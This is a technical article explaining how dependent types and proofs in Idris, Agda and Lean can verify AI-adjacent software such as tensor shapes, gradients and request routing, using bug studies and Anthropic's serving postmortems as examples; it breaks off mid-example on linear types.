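# Dependent types and proof for the software around AI models: what they guarantee and where they stop

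## Dependent types, proofs, tests and procedures

A dependent type is a type that mentions values, such as "list of length n" rather than just "list". The best-known languages with dependent types are Idris, Agda, Lean and Rocq. In these languages, a programmer can state a property of a program as a type, and a machine checks before the program runs that it has the property. The check covers every possible run, so it amounts to a mathematical proof.

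Such proofs bear on artificial intelligence indirectly. For most of what people want from a language model, such as a true answer or a sensible plan, nobody has an exact statement that a machine could check. But a model relies on ordinary programs to feed it data, carry its inputs and outputs, and limit what it can access, and programmers can state exactly what many of those programs should do.

### The software around a model

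The learned component of a system is the part whose behaviour comes from trained parameters, such as a neural network or a language model. An AI-adjacent component is conventionally written software that runs, feeds, restricts or monitors a learned component. Examples include data pipelines that clean and order training examples, and tensor code, which does the arithmetic on the large arrays of numbers (tensors) that make up a neural network. Other examples are serving routers, which pick a server for each request, and tool gateways, which allow or refuse each action of an agent (a model that acts through other software). In a car steered by a neural network, the controller code that turns the network's output into a steering command is also an AI-adjacent component.

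*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) draws a similar distinction in its study of 409 fixed bugs in five popular frameworks for building agents. It counts only defects in a framework's own source code, which occur however capable the model is. It excludes mistakes by developers who misuse a framework, as well as "task-level failures", in which the code works as intended but the agent still fails, for instance because the model made something up. Proofs about conventional code can cover the defects and the misuse, but not what the model makes up. The code that connects a framework to its model had the most bugs, a quarter of the total, yet developers added a test with only 47% of the fixes there.

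Inference engines, the programs that load a language model and generate text with it, have a comparable record. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs from five of them. About 65% of the bugs caused a crash. The others included garbled or endless output, settings that had no effect, and model files that looked complete but were wrong. In 53 cases the cause was a tensor of the wrong shape, such as a five-dimensional array passed to an operation that accepts three or four dimensions. A type can rule out this kind of mistake. But about 29% of the causes were in the environment, such as incompatible hardware, missing libraries and changed versions, and a proof about source code would not prevent most of those.

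To a user, a fault in this surrounding software can look just like a fault in the model. In August 2025 a router at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began sending some short requests to servers configured for very long inputs. Users saw worse answers and could not tell that the router was the cause. The error at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A routine change to load balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.

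### Types with values in them

Conventional languages keep types and values separate. Haskell, a functional language from which Idris takes much of its syntax, has a type for integers and a type for lists of integers, and its compiler rejects a program that uses one where the other belongs. But the type "list of integers" covers lists of any length, so a program that reads the tenth entry compiles and then fails on a list of three. The Idris 2 documentation's *Introduction* explains that with dependent types, a list's type can include its length, and a function's type can then describe how the function affects that length.

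The standard example is the vector, a list with its length in its type:

```idris
data Vect : Nat -> Type -> Type where
  Nil  : Vect 0 a                        -- the empty vector
  (::) : a -> Vect k a -> Vect (S k) a   -- one element, then k more
```

The first line declares that `Vect` takes a natural number (`Nat`) and a type and returns a type. `Vect 3 Int` is the type of lists of exactly three integers. Idris builds the natural numbers from zero, written `Z` or `0`, and a successor operation `S` that adds one, so 3 is `S (S (S Z))`. The second line gives `Nil` length 0 for any element type `a`. On the third line, `::` adds one element to the front of a vector of length `k` to make a vector of length `S k`. These are the only two ways to build a vector, so the number in the type always equals the number of elements. Idris Community's *Length-Indexed Lists*, a chapter of an online tutorial,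 shows that declaring a value as `Vect 0 Integer` and then defining it as `[12]` causes a compile-time error.

Joining two vectors shows what the compiler does with this information:

```idris
append : Vect n a            -- given a vector of length n
      -> Vect m a            -- and another of length m,
      -> Vect (n + m) a      -- return one of length n + m
append []              ys = ys
append (first :: rest) ys = first :: append rest ys
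```

The first three lines are the function's type, which specifies that the result has length `n + m`. The next line handles an empty first vector. There `n` is 0, so the result must have length `0 + m`. Idris computes this to `m`, which is the length of `ys`. The last line handles a first vector with at least one element. If `rest` has length `k`, then `append rest ys` has length `k + m`, and the extra element in front brings it to `S (k + m)`, as the type requires. The Idris 2 documentation's *Types and Functions* includes a version with a mistake in the last line, which joins `xs` to itself instead of to `ys`. Idris rejects it and reports a mismatch between `k` and `m`.

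That slip is a typical programming error, and it would have compiled with ordinary lists. But the type fixes only the length of the result, so a version of `append` that returned all the right elements in reverse order would pass the same check. A specification is the exact statement that a proof establishes about a program. Here it covers only length, so a programmer who cares about order has to specify that too.

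Reading an element by its position needs one more type, `Fin n`, whose values are the numbers from 0 up to but not including `n`:

```idris
data Fin : Nat -> Type where
  FZ : Fin (S k)             -- zero, below any successor
  FS : Fin k -> Fin (S k)    -- one more than a number below k

index : Fin n -> Vect n a -> a
index FZ     (x :: _)    = x
index (FS i) (_ :: rest) = index i rest
```

`FZ` stands for position zero and exists only for vectors with at least one element. `FS` turns a position below `k` into the next position, which is below `S k`. The type of `index` uses the same `n` for the vector's length and the position's bound, so the position must lie within that vector. At position zero, `index` returns the first element. At any other position, it drops the first element and lowers the position by one. Position 3, written `FS (FS (FS FZ))`, requires a vector of at least four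 elements, so a program that applies it to `[10, 20, 30]` does not compile. The code has no case for the empty vector. As Idris Community's *Fin* explains, an empty vector has length 0 and `Fin 0` has no values, so no call could reach that case. `index` therefore needs no bounds check at run time.

When a position comes from outside the program, such as in a user's request, the program must still compare it with the length and either turn it into a `Fin n` or handle the failure. The type moves this check to the edge of the program and makes it impossible to forget. In a language without dependent types, `index` usually returns an optional element, and every caller has to handle the missing case, even callers whose positions are always valid.

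Programs can also compute types. *Idris 2* (Brady, 2021) presents a version of the C function `printf`, which fills values into a text template. The template determines the number and types of the function's other arguments.

### Propositions as types, proofs as programs

An equation can be a type too. In Idris `2 + 2 = 4` is a type, and its values are proofs of the equation. The only way to make such a value is `Refl`, short for reflexivity, which has the type `x = x`:

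```idris
twoPlusTwo : 2 + 2 = 4
twoPlusTwo = Refl          -- accepted

twoPlusTwoBad : 2 + 2 = 5
twoPlusTwoBad = Refl       -- rejected: 4 is not 5
```

In the accepted definition, both sides of the equation evaluate to 4, so `Refl` type-checks. In the other, they evaluate to 4 and 5, so Idris reports an error. The declaration `twoPlusTwoBad : 2 + 2 = 5` is legal in itself, since a person can state a false proposition, but no program has this type.

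Logicians call this pairing of propositions with types, and of proofs with programs, the Curry–Howard correspondence. It pays off with statements about infinitely many cases. The Idris 2 documentation's *Theorem Proving* proves that adding zero on the right changes no natural number:

```idris
plusReducesZ : (n : Nat) -> n = plus n Z
plusReducesZ Z     = Refl                       -- zero
plusReducesZ (S k) = cong S (plusReducesZ k)    -- from k to k + 1
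```

This function takes any number `n` and returns a proof of the equation for that `n`. When `n` is zero, both sides compute to the same value. When `n` is `S k`, the function calls itself on `k` to get a proof that `k` equals `plus k Z`, then uses the library function `cong` to add one to both sides. This is proof by induction, and it establishes the equation for every `n`, which testing individual values cannot do.

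Idris represents falsehood with the type `Void`, which has no values. A function from a proposition to `Void` proves that the proposition is false, because if the proposition had a proof, the function would turn it into a value that cannot exist. The Idris documentation uses this method to prove that zero is not the successor of any natural number. Idris also has a function from `Void` to every other type, which corresponds to the logical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. A single value of type `Void` would therefore make the whole system unreliable, because every proposition could be proved, including 2 + 2 = 5.

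### Why a proof needs total functions

Two quite ordinary programming habits produce such a value. One is a function that ignores some inputs. Suppose `hd` returns the first element of a list and has no case for the empty list. Applied to an empty list of `Void`, it has the type `Void`, although it would crash if anyone ran it. The other habit is an endless loop:

```idris
falsehood : Void
falsehood = falsehood
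```

The right-hand side has the promised type because it is what the line above declares, but it never produces a value. A proof therefore has to be a total function, meaning one that covers every input of its type and always terminates. Some programs, such as routers and controllers, should run forever. For these, "total" means that the program always produces its next piece of output.

Idris checks coverage by default. If a function on optional values has a case for "present" and none for "absent", the compiler reports the missing case and rejects the definition, unless the programmer has marked the function `partial`. Termination is harder to check, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. The checker instead tests a sufficient condition, that each chain of recursive calls makes some argument smaller. `plusReducesZ` passes because it receives `S k` and calls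 itself on `k`. A total function must also call only total functions, and it must avoid data types that contain functions taking the same data type as input. Such types would allow infinite loops even without explicit recursion.

The termination check is conservative, so it rejects some functions that do terminate. The Idris 2 documentation gives the example of a textbook sorting function, which Idris rejects because the checker does not detect that filtering a list never makes it longer. Programmers can override the checker in such cases, at their own risk. Idris requires termination only if the programmer sets a compiler flag or puts `%default total` at the top of a file. Successful compilation is therefore weaker evidence about a program when this requirement is off. The documentation also warns that the totality checker may still accept functions that are not total, and advises against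 relying on it for proofs. According to Idris' *Releases* page, the checker has followed a published method since version 0.7.0 that tracks how arguments shrink across chains of calls. The notes for version 0.8.0 describe a further refinement.

Edwin Brady of the University of St Andrews designed Idris for general-purpose programming and wrote its second version, Idris 2, in Idris itself. The current release is 0.8.0, from 31 October 2025. Idris 2 adds linear types, which can require a program to use a value exactly once. Agda has a similar type system but puts less emphasis on compiled programs that interact with the outside world. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are primarily proof assistants, though both are also programming languages. Their users mostly build proofs with commands called tactics, and a comparatively small part of the system, the kernel, checks each finished proof.

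### What a proof rests on

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out as hardware does. Its faults are there from the start, and a program either meets its specification or doesn't. This explains much of the appeal of proof, which settles the question for every input of the stated type, including inputs nobody thought to try.

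A proof's guarantee about the running program depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold of that program. The trusted base includes the specification, as the reversed `append` showed. It also includes the kernel, or whatever else checks the proof, since an error there (a soundness bug) could let a false statement through. The other parts are the compiler, which translates the source code into machine instructions, the runtime system, which manages memory and input, and the hardware, which has to behave as the proof assumes. Even simple arithmetic can lie outside the proof. Idris Community's *Notes on Totality Checking* gives the example of subtraction on 32-bit numbers, which each Idris code generator implements separately, so the totality checker has no information about it.

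Compilers do have bugs, and one of them caused one of Anthropic's faults in August 2025. To choose the next word, Claude's serving software needs to find the words with the highest probabilities, and for speed it used an approximate method on Google's TPU chips. A hidden bug in the chips' compiler sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic reported that the bug on the TPUs appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated circumstances, such as whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Even a valid proof that the source code was correct would not have prevented some users from receiving the wrong words.

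### What a million clean tests establish

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Fuzzing is testing with many automatically generated inputs, usually to find crashes. In differential random testing, two implementations receive the same random inputs and the tester looks for differences in their results. Tests have an advantage over proofs because they run the real compiled program on real hardware, so they can expose a fault anywhere in the trusted base.

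Their weakness is coverage, and for random tests one can put a number on it. Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that still sits tolerably with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The failure rate is therefore at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero.

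If *n* = 1,000,000 tests run without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. That is low enough for many purposes, but a service with ten million requests a day could still fail thirty times a day at that rate. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure.

Requirements for critical systems are far stricter. Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one. They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate reliability from bugs already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, engineers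 would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that one can claim only relatively modest reliability on scientific grounds.

Tests can cover as much as a proof when a function has few enough possible inputs to try them all. A function of a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion, and a computer can try every one. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month, testable in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. They added that real-time systems, such as flight controls with ten inputs a second, are very different.

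The 3/*n* bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and for AI-adjacent software this condition may matter more than the arithmetic. Consider a function that adds 3 to a 32-bit number and crashes if the result is 13, so that only the input 10 triggers the crash. A million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of hitting it. They will almost certainly pass, and the conclusion that fewer than 3 in a million random inputs fail will be true. But an attacker who finds the bug, by reading the code or by searching, can send 10 every time and make the program fail every time. More sophisticated fuzzers analyze the program's conditions and solve for inputs that satisfy them, which would find this bug at once. However, inputs chosen this way are no longer independent samples, so a clean run of them gives no 3/*n* bound.

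Rare circumstances can do the same damage without an attacker. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming agent, to save costs. When a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning from the conversation once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, and Claude began to seem forgetful and repeat itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated verification, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Tests cannot catch such a bug if they never leave a session idle for over an hour. A programmer could state the property "delete at most once per idle period" exactly and prove it for all sessions, but someone would first have had to think of it.

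A tester also has to recognise a failure. Crashes are easy to recognise, but more than a third of the inference-engine bugs that Liu and colleagues collected did not cause one, and nobody can specify in advance a single correct reply to a prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest watching for signs such as garbled characters, excessive length and repetition. In August 2025, Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

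### Assurance from procedure

Procedural assurance is confidence in software based on how people made and reviewed it, including the standard they followed, the records they kept, the audits they passed and who signed off. Certification in regulated industries relies mainly on this kind of assurance. A complete file shows that a second engineer reviewed each change and that each requirement has a test. From this and past experience, a regulator infers that serious faults are unlikely. The inference may well be sound, but it doesn't give a failure rate or rule out any particular failure.

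British safety practice calls for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, writing at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argued that measured reliability helps to show that a system meets that test. He thought measurement was feasible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to list it as an explicit objective, so a team that only follows the standard may miss a risk reduction it could have achieved.

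Procedure, unlike proofs or tests, can help people choose the right specification. A kernel checks a proof against whatever specification it receives, and a test compares a result with whatever answer the tester expected. People who know what the system is for have to decide, for example, that "at most once per idle period" is what the software ought to do, or that the length of a list matters and its order does not. About all anyone can do to make their judgement more reliable is to have others review it and to record the reasons.

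## Tensor code in Idris: ruling out shape errors

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes, and its shape is the list of its sizes along those axes. A batch of 32 greyscale images with 784 pixels each has shape [32, 784]. With three colour values per pixel, the shape is [32, 784, 3]. A single number has the empty shape []. Most operations in a neural network put conditions on shapes. Matrix multiplication, for example, requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows, so [n, m] times [m, p] gives [n, p].

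Most people write neural networks in Python, with frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, where a shape error usually appears only when the faulty line runs. *CheckedShapes*, by Pock, Taruno and Xu, gives an example from attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. A short PyTorch function multiplies a matrix of queries by the transpose of a matrix of keys, and it works when both have n rows and d columns. But programmers commonly stack b such matrices into one tensor of shape [b, n, d]. PyTorch's transpose then reverses the shape to [d, n, b], but the formula needs [b, d, n], so the multiplication fails. If that line comes at the end of a long job, any unsaved work is lost.

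There is little evidence on how often shape errors happen. Pock and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Islam and colleagues in which shape errors made up 45% of the bugs in TensorFlow code. Among the inference-engine bugs that Liu and colleagues classified, the share was about 6%. The gap is plausible, since people building a new model change its shapes all the time, while an inference engine runs a limited set of designs for many users. Both figures are shares of bugs rather than rates per program, and both leave out errors that programmers fixed quickly without reporting them.

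### spidr: a shape in every tensor's type

spidr is an Idris library for machine learning by Joel Berkeley, who calls it a research project. It puts the shape and the kind of number into the type, so `Tensor [32, 784] F64` is the type of 32-by-784 arrays of 64-bit floating-point numbers. The library's main source file, *Tensor* (Berkeley, 2021), defines matrix multiplication as an operator `@@`. Without its two side conditions, the type is:

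```idris
(@@) : Tensor [n, S m] dtype       -- n rows, S m columns
    -> Tensor (S m :: tl) dtype    -- the first size must also be S m
    -> Tensor (n :: tl) dtype      -- S m disappears from the result
```

`S m` is a successor, so it stands for any size of at least one, and `tl` is whatever remains of the second shape. Now take a layer that turns each of the 32 images into ten scores, one for each digit the image might show:

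```idris
images  : Tensor [32, 784] F64
weights : Tensor [784, 10] F64

scores : Tensor [32, 10] F64
scores = images @@ weights         -- accepted

wrong : Tensor [32, 10] F64
wrong = images @@ weights.T        -- rejected: 784 is not 10
```

For `scores`, Idris sets `n` to 32, `S m` to 784 and `tl` to `[10]`, which gives the declared result. In the last line, `.T` transposes the weights to shape [10, 784], so `S m` would have to be both 784 and 10. Idris reports the mismatch before the program loads any images.

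One side condition is that the elements support arithmetic. The other is a proof that `tl` has at most one entry, so that the second argument is a matrix or a vector. Idris searches for small proofs like this automatically and erases them before the program runs. `reshape`, which arranges the same elements in a new shape, also requires a proof that the old and new shapes hold the same number of elements.

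The sizes can also be variables:

```idris
stack : Tensor [a, c] F64          -- a rows
     -> Tensor [b, c] F64          -- b more rows of the same width
     -> Tensor [a + b, c] F64
stack x y = concat 0 x y           -- axis 0: one below the other
```

Once this definition compiles, its shapes are correct for every `a`, `b` and `c`. Berkeley's short post *Well-typed, accelerated tensors* shows the corresponding mistake, in which the type requires the two matrices side by side but the code joins them along axis 0, so the compiler rejects it. Using variables for the dimensions also lets the compiler catch errors that particular numbers can hide. If b, n and d in the attention example are all 64, the faulty PyTorch line runs and multiplies along the wrong axes. An Idris function with the same mistake, written for arbitrary b, n and d, would not type-check, because nothing makes them equal.

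A spidr program can run fast, even though Idris itself would be slow at heavy arithmetic, because that arithmetic runs outside Idris. Each spidr operation adds a node to a graph that describes the computation, and a call to `eval` sends the graph through PJRT, an interface from the OpenXLA project, to a compiler for the target chip. The plugins that come with spidr, for ordinary processors and Nvidia GPUs, use the XLA compiler.

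According to spidr's documentation, a program that compiles will run, as long as the hardware can run it. This depends partly on library code that Idris does not fully check. The constructors of a `Vect` ensure that it has the right length. But spidr's `Tensor` has a constructor that takes a graph node, whose own type contains no shape, and attaches whatever shape the library code declares. Only the library code can call this constructor. When `.T` turns [m, n] into [n, m], Idris checks that callers treat the result as [n, m], but it does not check that the underlying node transposes. If the compiler or the device reports an error anyway, `eval` crashes the program. The source wraps that crash in `assert_total`, an escape hatch (a language feature that tells the checker to accept something without proof).

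Some indices are known only when the graph runs, and the type gives much less protection for these. If such an index is out of range, spidr moves it into range, so a request for row 10 of a five-row tensor returns the last row. The program does not crash, but it continues with the wrong row.

### Trees and named axes

Shapes so far have been lists of numbers, which suit images but not parse trees or algebraic expressions. TensorType, another Idris 2 library, generalises the idea to containers. A container describes a data type by its possible shapes and, for each shape, the positions where data can sit. A list of length 3 has three positions, and a binary tree has one for each path that leads to a value. A tree-shaped tensor is indexed by such a path, for example "right, then stop", and Idris rejects a path that leaves the tree. The library also extends linear algebra to containers, so it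 can take the dot product of two trees even if they have different numbers of elements.

Gavranović (2026) argues in *TensorType* that researchers who work with proofs, expressions and other structured data now have to flatten them into sequences, which loses information that should guide learning. The library improves correctness by extending compile-time bounds checks to irregular data. Its documentation describes it as very early-stage and not yet fast, and lists automatic differentiation, which training needs, as a planned feature.

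Its source file *Data.Tensor.Shape.Shape* also gives each axis a name that stays with the tensor. For example, a shape can have a "batchSize" axis with 128 entries and a "feat" axis with 64. If both axes had 64 entries, a tensor and its transpose would have the same plain shape but different named shapes. Idris rejects a shape in which two axes share a name but differ in size.

The function that renames an axis uses `believe_me`, which supplies any missing proof, to assert that the new name causes no conflict. The function's type doesn't guarantee this. Renaming "feat" to "batchSize" in the shape above would produce the same combination that Idris rejects when a programmer writes it out. A comment in the file suggests how to remove the `believe_me`.

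### Checking one set of sizes

Idris accepts `a + b` as the number of rows in `stack` because `concat` produces that exact expression. Checking is harder when two expressions are equal but written differently. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (Suwa and Igarashi, ECOOP 2026) gives the example of a function that stacks matrices B, C and B again, then multiplies a matrix A by the result. If B has m rows and C has k, the stack has m + k + m rows, but the programmer may have declared A with k + 2m columns. A type checker that compares expressions by computing them can't reduce these two to the same form while m and k are unknown, so the programmer has to prove a lemma, as with adding zero on the right.

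Suwa and Igarashi suspect that such proofs help keep dependent types out of everyday software development. A small change to the program can force someone to redo the proofs, and automatic provers take an unpredictable amount of time. Their alternative runs each program in two stages. The first works only with sizes, at compile time, and the second does the tensor computation. For k = 1 and m = 2, the first stage computes 2 + 1 + 2 and 1 + 2 × 2, gets 5 both times, and generates code for an A with five columns. If the results differ, compilation stops with an error that points to the offending operation.

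They proved that code that passes the first stage contains no shape mismatches. They expect the check to typically take less than a tenth of a second. Their prototype checked ten example programs that they ported by hand from ocaml-torch, an OCaml interface to PyTorch.

The check is a test, but it can be exhaustive. If a model's sizes are fixed, checking that one set of sizes covers every later run. A library's users, however, will call its functions with sizes its author never tried. Suwa and Igarashi accept that a library needs proof for all sizes, and they intend their language for people who write particular models.

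### PyTorch in Lean, a network in Agda

Pock and colleagues, at the University of Washington, built a tool to check existing Python code by translating a subset of PyTorch into Lean, where automated tactics were supposed to prove that the shapes matched. It failed on batched matrix multiplication, which PyTorch programs use constantly. That operation accepts tensors with any number of leading axes, as long as these agree, so its natural type takes shapes `v ++ [m, n]` and `v ++ [n, d]`, where `++` joins lists and `v` can be any list. Given the shapes [3, 2, 4] and [3, 4, 5], Lean's type checker does not work out that `v` is [3], `m` is 2, `n` is 4 and `d` is 5, although a person sees this at once.

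They then changed the operation to require a separate proof that suitable values exist. Lean's general search tactic could not find them either, even for [2, 3] times [3, 4], where `v` is the empty list. The tool could verify only code whose annotations already matched the form of the proof, and the team could not try it on known bugs. They concluded that whole-program analysis, which has access to the concrete shapes at each call, is better suited to shape checking than a type system.

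The result counts against proving shapes for unmodified PyTorch, but less against libraries designed around types. spidr avoids the problem by limiting `@@` to matrices and vectors. For more axes it has `dotGeneral`, where the programmer lists which axes to match and which to multiply over, and Idris computes the result's shape from the inputs. This takes more code, and Berkeley warns that the function is not thoroughly tested.

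*Correctness is Demanding, Performance is Frustrating* (2024) goes further and builds a whole network in Agda, a proof assistant. Earlier work had written the same image-recognition network in SaC, a language for fast array programs, with speed competitive with TensorFlow and PyTorch. The Agda version uses arrays with any number of axes and a small embedded language for derivatives. According to Šinkarovs in *Correct by Construction Machine Learning*, the basic tensor operations take fewer than a hundred lines and no explicit proofs, the network's forward computation takes five lines, and the core of the differentiation takes about thirty. The types guarantee that every index is in bounds and that shapes agree.

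The Agda program simplifies its expressions, with a proof that the simplifications do not change their value. For speed, it then translates them into C, SaC or Futhark, which can generate code for GPUs. Šinkarovs reports that the generated code runs about as fast as TensorFlow or PyTorch on this example, but the two-page abstract gives no timings. The example shows that types need not slow a program down at run time, but because it is one simple network, it shows little about how the method would fare on a large model.

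### What the right shape leaves open

Suppose a programmer sees the error for `images @@ weights.T` and, in a hurry, reshapes the transposed weights to [784, 10]. Both shapes hold 7,840 numbers, so the program compiles. But reshaping is not transposing. It reads the numbers off in order and cuts them into new rows:

| Operation on [[1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 6]] | Result | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| transpose | [[1, 4], [2, 5], [3, 6]] | [3, 2] |
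| reshape | [[1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6]] | [3, 2] |

The network now runs with scrambled weights and gives poor answers, and no shape type will object.

Shape checks also miss swapped arguments. Suppose a program subtracts predictions from targets when it should do the opposite. Both arrays have shape [32, 10], so either order passes the check. If the difference serves as the training signal, its sign is wrong and training pushes the model away from the answers. Shape checks also can't catch images paired with labels from a different batch, a loss function that rewards the wrong thing, or weights from a failed training run, which have the same shape as good ones. A programmer could rule out the swap by giving predictions and targets separate types. But whether the data, loss and weights are right depends on what people want from the model, and often there is no exact statement of that to prove.

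The shape specification can also be wrong, and a proof assistant would enforce it anyway. A 2024 post by the CyberCat Institute, a research organisation that applies category theory, builds a small neural network in Idris. One of its layers is ReLU, which replaces every negative number in a vector with zero and so cannot change the vector's length. The working code gives it the type "length n to length n". Later the post sketches a version that would hand the computation to the Python library NumPy, and declares its type as "length m to length n", where m and n are unrelated. A network that followed a four-output layer with a seven-output ReLU would satisfy that type. *CheckedShapes* contains a similar mistake. As printed, its revised type for multiplication compares the rows of the second matrix with the rows of the first, when it should compare them with the columns of the first.

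### Proving that a gradient is right

Training depends on the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Frameworks compute it by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule of calculus to each operation, usually from the output back to the inputs. spidr has an experimental version, `grad`, for part of its operations. Its documentation uses the function

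f(x₀, x₁) = x₀ / x₁, with ∂f/∂x₀ = 1/x₁ and ∂f/∂x₁ = −x₀/x₁².

At (3, 2) the gradient is (0.5, −0.75). An implementation that dropped the minus sign and returned (0.5, 0.75) would have the same type, as would one that always returned zeros. The CyberCat network has the same limit, because its author wrote each layer's backward step by hand and the types check only the shapes.

Testing catches simple errors well here. A tester moves x₁ slightly in both directions and measures the slope. The result, (f(3, 2.001) − f(3, 1.999)) / 0.002, is about −0.75, which exposes the lost sign. But this test covers only one function at one point, and rounding makes the comparison inexact. A proof has to state its conditions for every point. ReLU, for example, has no derivative at zero, so a theorem about its derivative must exclude that input or specify what the program should return there.

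In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad, a training system written in Lean. It handles models that make random draws during training, so the gradient from any one draw is only an estimate. They proved that these estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average over all possible draws is the true gradient. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the program used floating point. They also used Certigrad to train a model that learns to compress and generate images, and found performance comparable to TensorFlow's.

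*Automatic Differentiation for ML-family languages* (2022) proves a more general result. "ML" here means the family of programming languages that includes OCaml, not machine learning. The proof defines a relation between a function and a companion function that also carries derivatives, then shows that each construct of the language preserves it. By induction, the relation holds between every program in the language and its differentiated version. The result extends to arrays because an array of numbers has the same mathematical meaning as a list. Unlike Certigrad's proof, which was about the code that ran, this theorem is about a method of differentiation, so a framework that uses the method could still implement it incorrectly.

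A correct gradient makes training do what the loss function specifies, but the loss function may be a poor one, and the trained weights may still be bad.

### What proof would have needed to cover at Anthropic

The three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025 are a useful test because all were in conventional software and none, as Anthropic describes them, was a shape error. Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss formal proof, so the assessment of what a proof would have needed to cover is not Anthropic's.

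The routing fault, which sent short requests to servers for long ones, is the best candidate. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some suffered repeatedly, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. A dependent type can state the rule:

```idris
data Pool = Standard | LongContext

poolFor : Request -> Pool                     -- the rule

route : (r : Request) -> Server (poolFor r)   -- the router must obey it
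```

With this type, the compiler would reject any router code that could send a short request to a long-context server, whether in the original version or in a later change to load balancing. A real version would also need a result for the case where no suitable server is free. The proof would assume that each server's label matches its configuration and that no request reaches a server by another path. Those assumptions need checks on the running system.

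The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave high probability to words that should almost never appear, so some users who asked a question in English found Thai characters in the answer. A proof should show that, for every configuration the servers accept, the optimised code computes the same probabilities as a simple reference version, within a stated error. A specification that banned Thai characters from English answers would be wrong, because a user may ask for a translation. The proof would need a formal model of both versions and of the configuration settings, including how each setting affects rounding, which is far more work than verifying the router. Anthropic instead added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, which would catch this symptom but not a fault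 that favoured the wrong English words.

The property for the third fault is short to state. When the software selects the most probable words, the most probable one must be among them. A proof of this about the source code would have passed despite the fault, because the cause was a bug in XLA's compiler for TPUs. The proof would also have had to cover the compiled program, using either a verified compiler or a separate proof for each compilation that the output matches the source.

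An earlier problem with the same step shows how easily a proof could have assumed something false. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word. The model computed probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler could by default convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, two parts of the program could rank different words first. A proof that assumed both parts used the same precision would have been valid, but it would have described a different program from the one that ran. Engineers added a workaround, which happened to also hide the compiler bug. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause, and this exposed the compiler bug. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of selecting the words, which was no longer much slower.

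## Protocols in Idris 2: model output, resources and the order of steps

A tensor's shape is a property of a single value, but many rules for the software around a model are about the order of events. An agent's program should get approval before it deletes a file and close connections it no longer needs. The types described so far cannot enforce such rules on their own. If a program opens a file, closes it and then reads from it, the file's variable still has the type it had when the file was open. Idris 2 deals with this by tracking how often a program uses each variable.

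### Quantities

Idris 2 builds on Quantitative Type Theory, a core language that Bob Atkey and Conor McBride developed. Every variable has a quantity, which *Idris 2* defines by how often the running program uses the variable:

- 0: never
- 1: exactly once
- unrestricted: any number of times

A programmer writes 0 or 1 in front of the variable's name, and an argument with neither is unrestricted. Variables that appear only inside a type, such as the `n` in `Vect n a`, get quantity 0 automatically.

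The compiler uses variables of quantity 0 for type checking and then erases them, so they take up no memory in the running program. Brady gives the example of a type for compressed lists, which stores a run such as "aaaa" as one letter and a count. The type includes the original list with quantity 0, so a programmer can specify in the decompression function's type that the result equals the original. The function has to rebuild the list from the letters and counts. Idris rejects a version that returns the original directly, because the original doesn't exist at run time.

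Programmers call a variable of quantity 1 linear. The Idris 2 documentation's *Multiplicities* shows what happens when a function tries to copy one:

```idris
duplicate : (1 x : a) -> (a, a)
duplicate x = (x, x)     -- rejected: "There are 2 uses of linear name x"
```

### A cash machine, step by step

Brady uses linear variables to describe a cash machine, which should dispense money only after a customer has inserted a card and entered the right PIN. The machine has three states. The type of each operation gives the state it needs and the state it leaves behind. In slightly simplified form:

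```idris
data ATMState = Ready | CardInserted | Session
data PINCheck = CorrectPIN | IncorrectPIN

afterPIN : PINCheck -> ATMState
afterPIN CorrectPIN   = Session
afterPIN IncorrectPIN = CardInserted

initATM    : L1 IO (ATM Ready)
insertCard : (1 _ : ATM Ready) -> L1 IO (ATM CardInserted)
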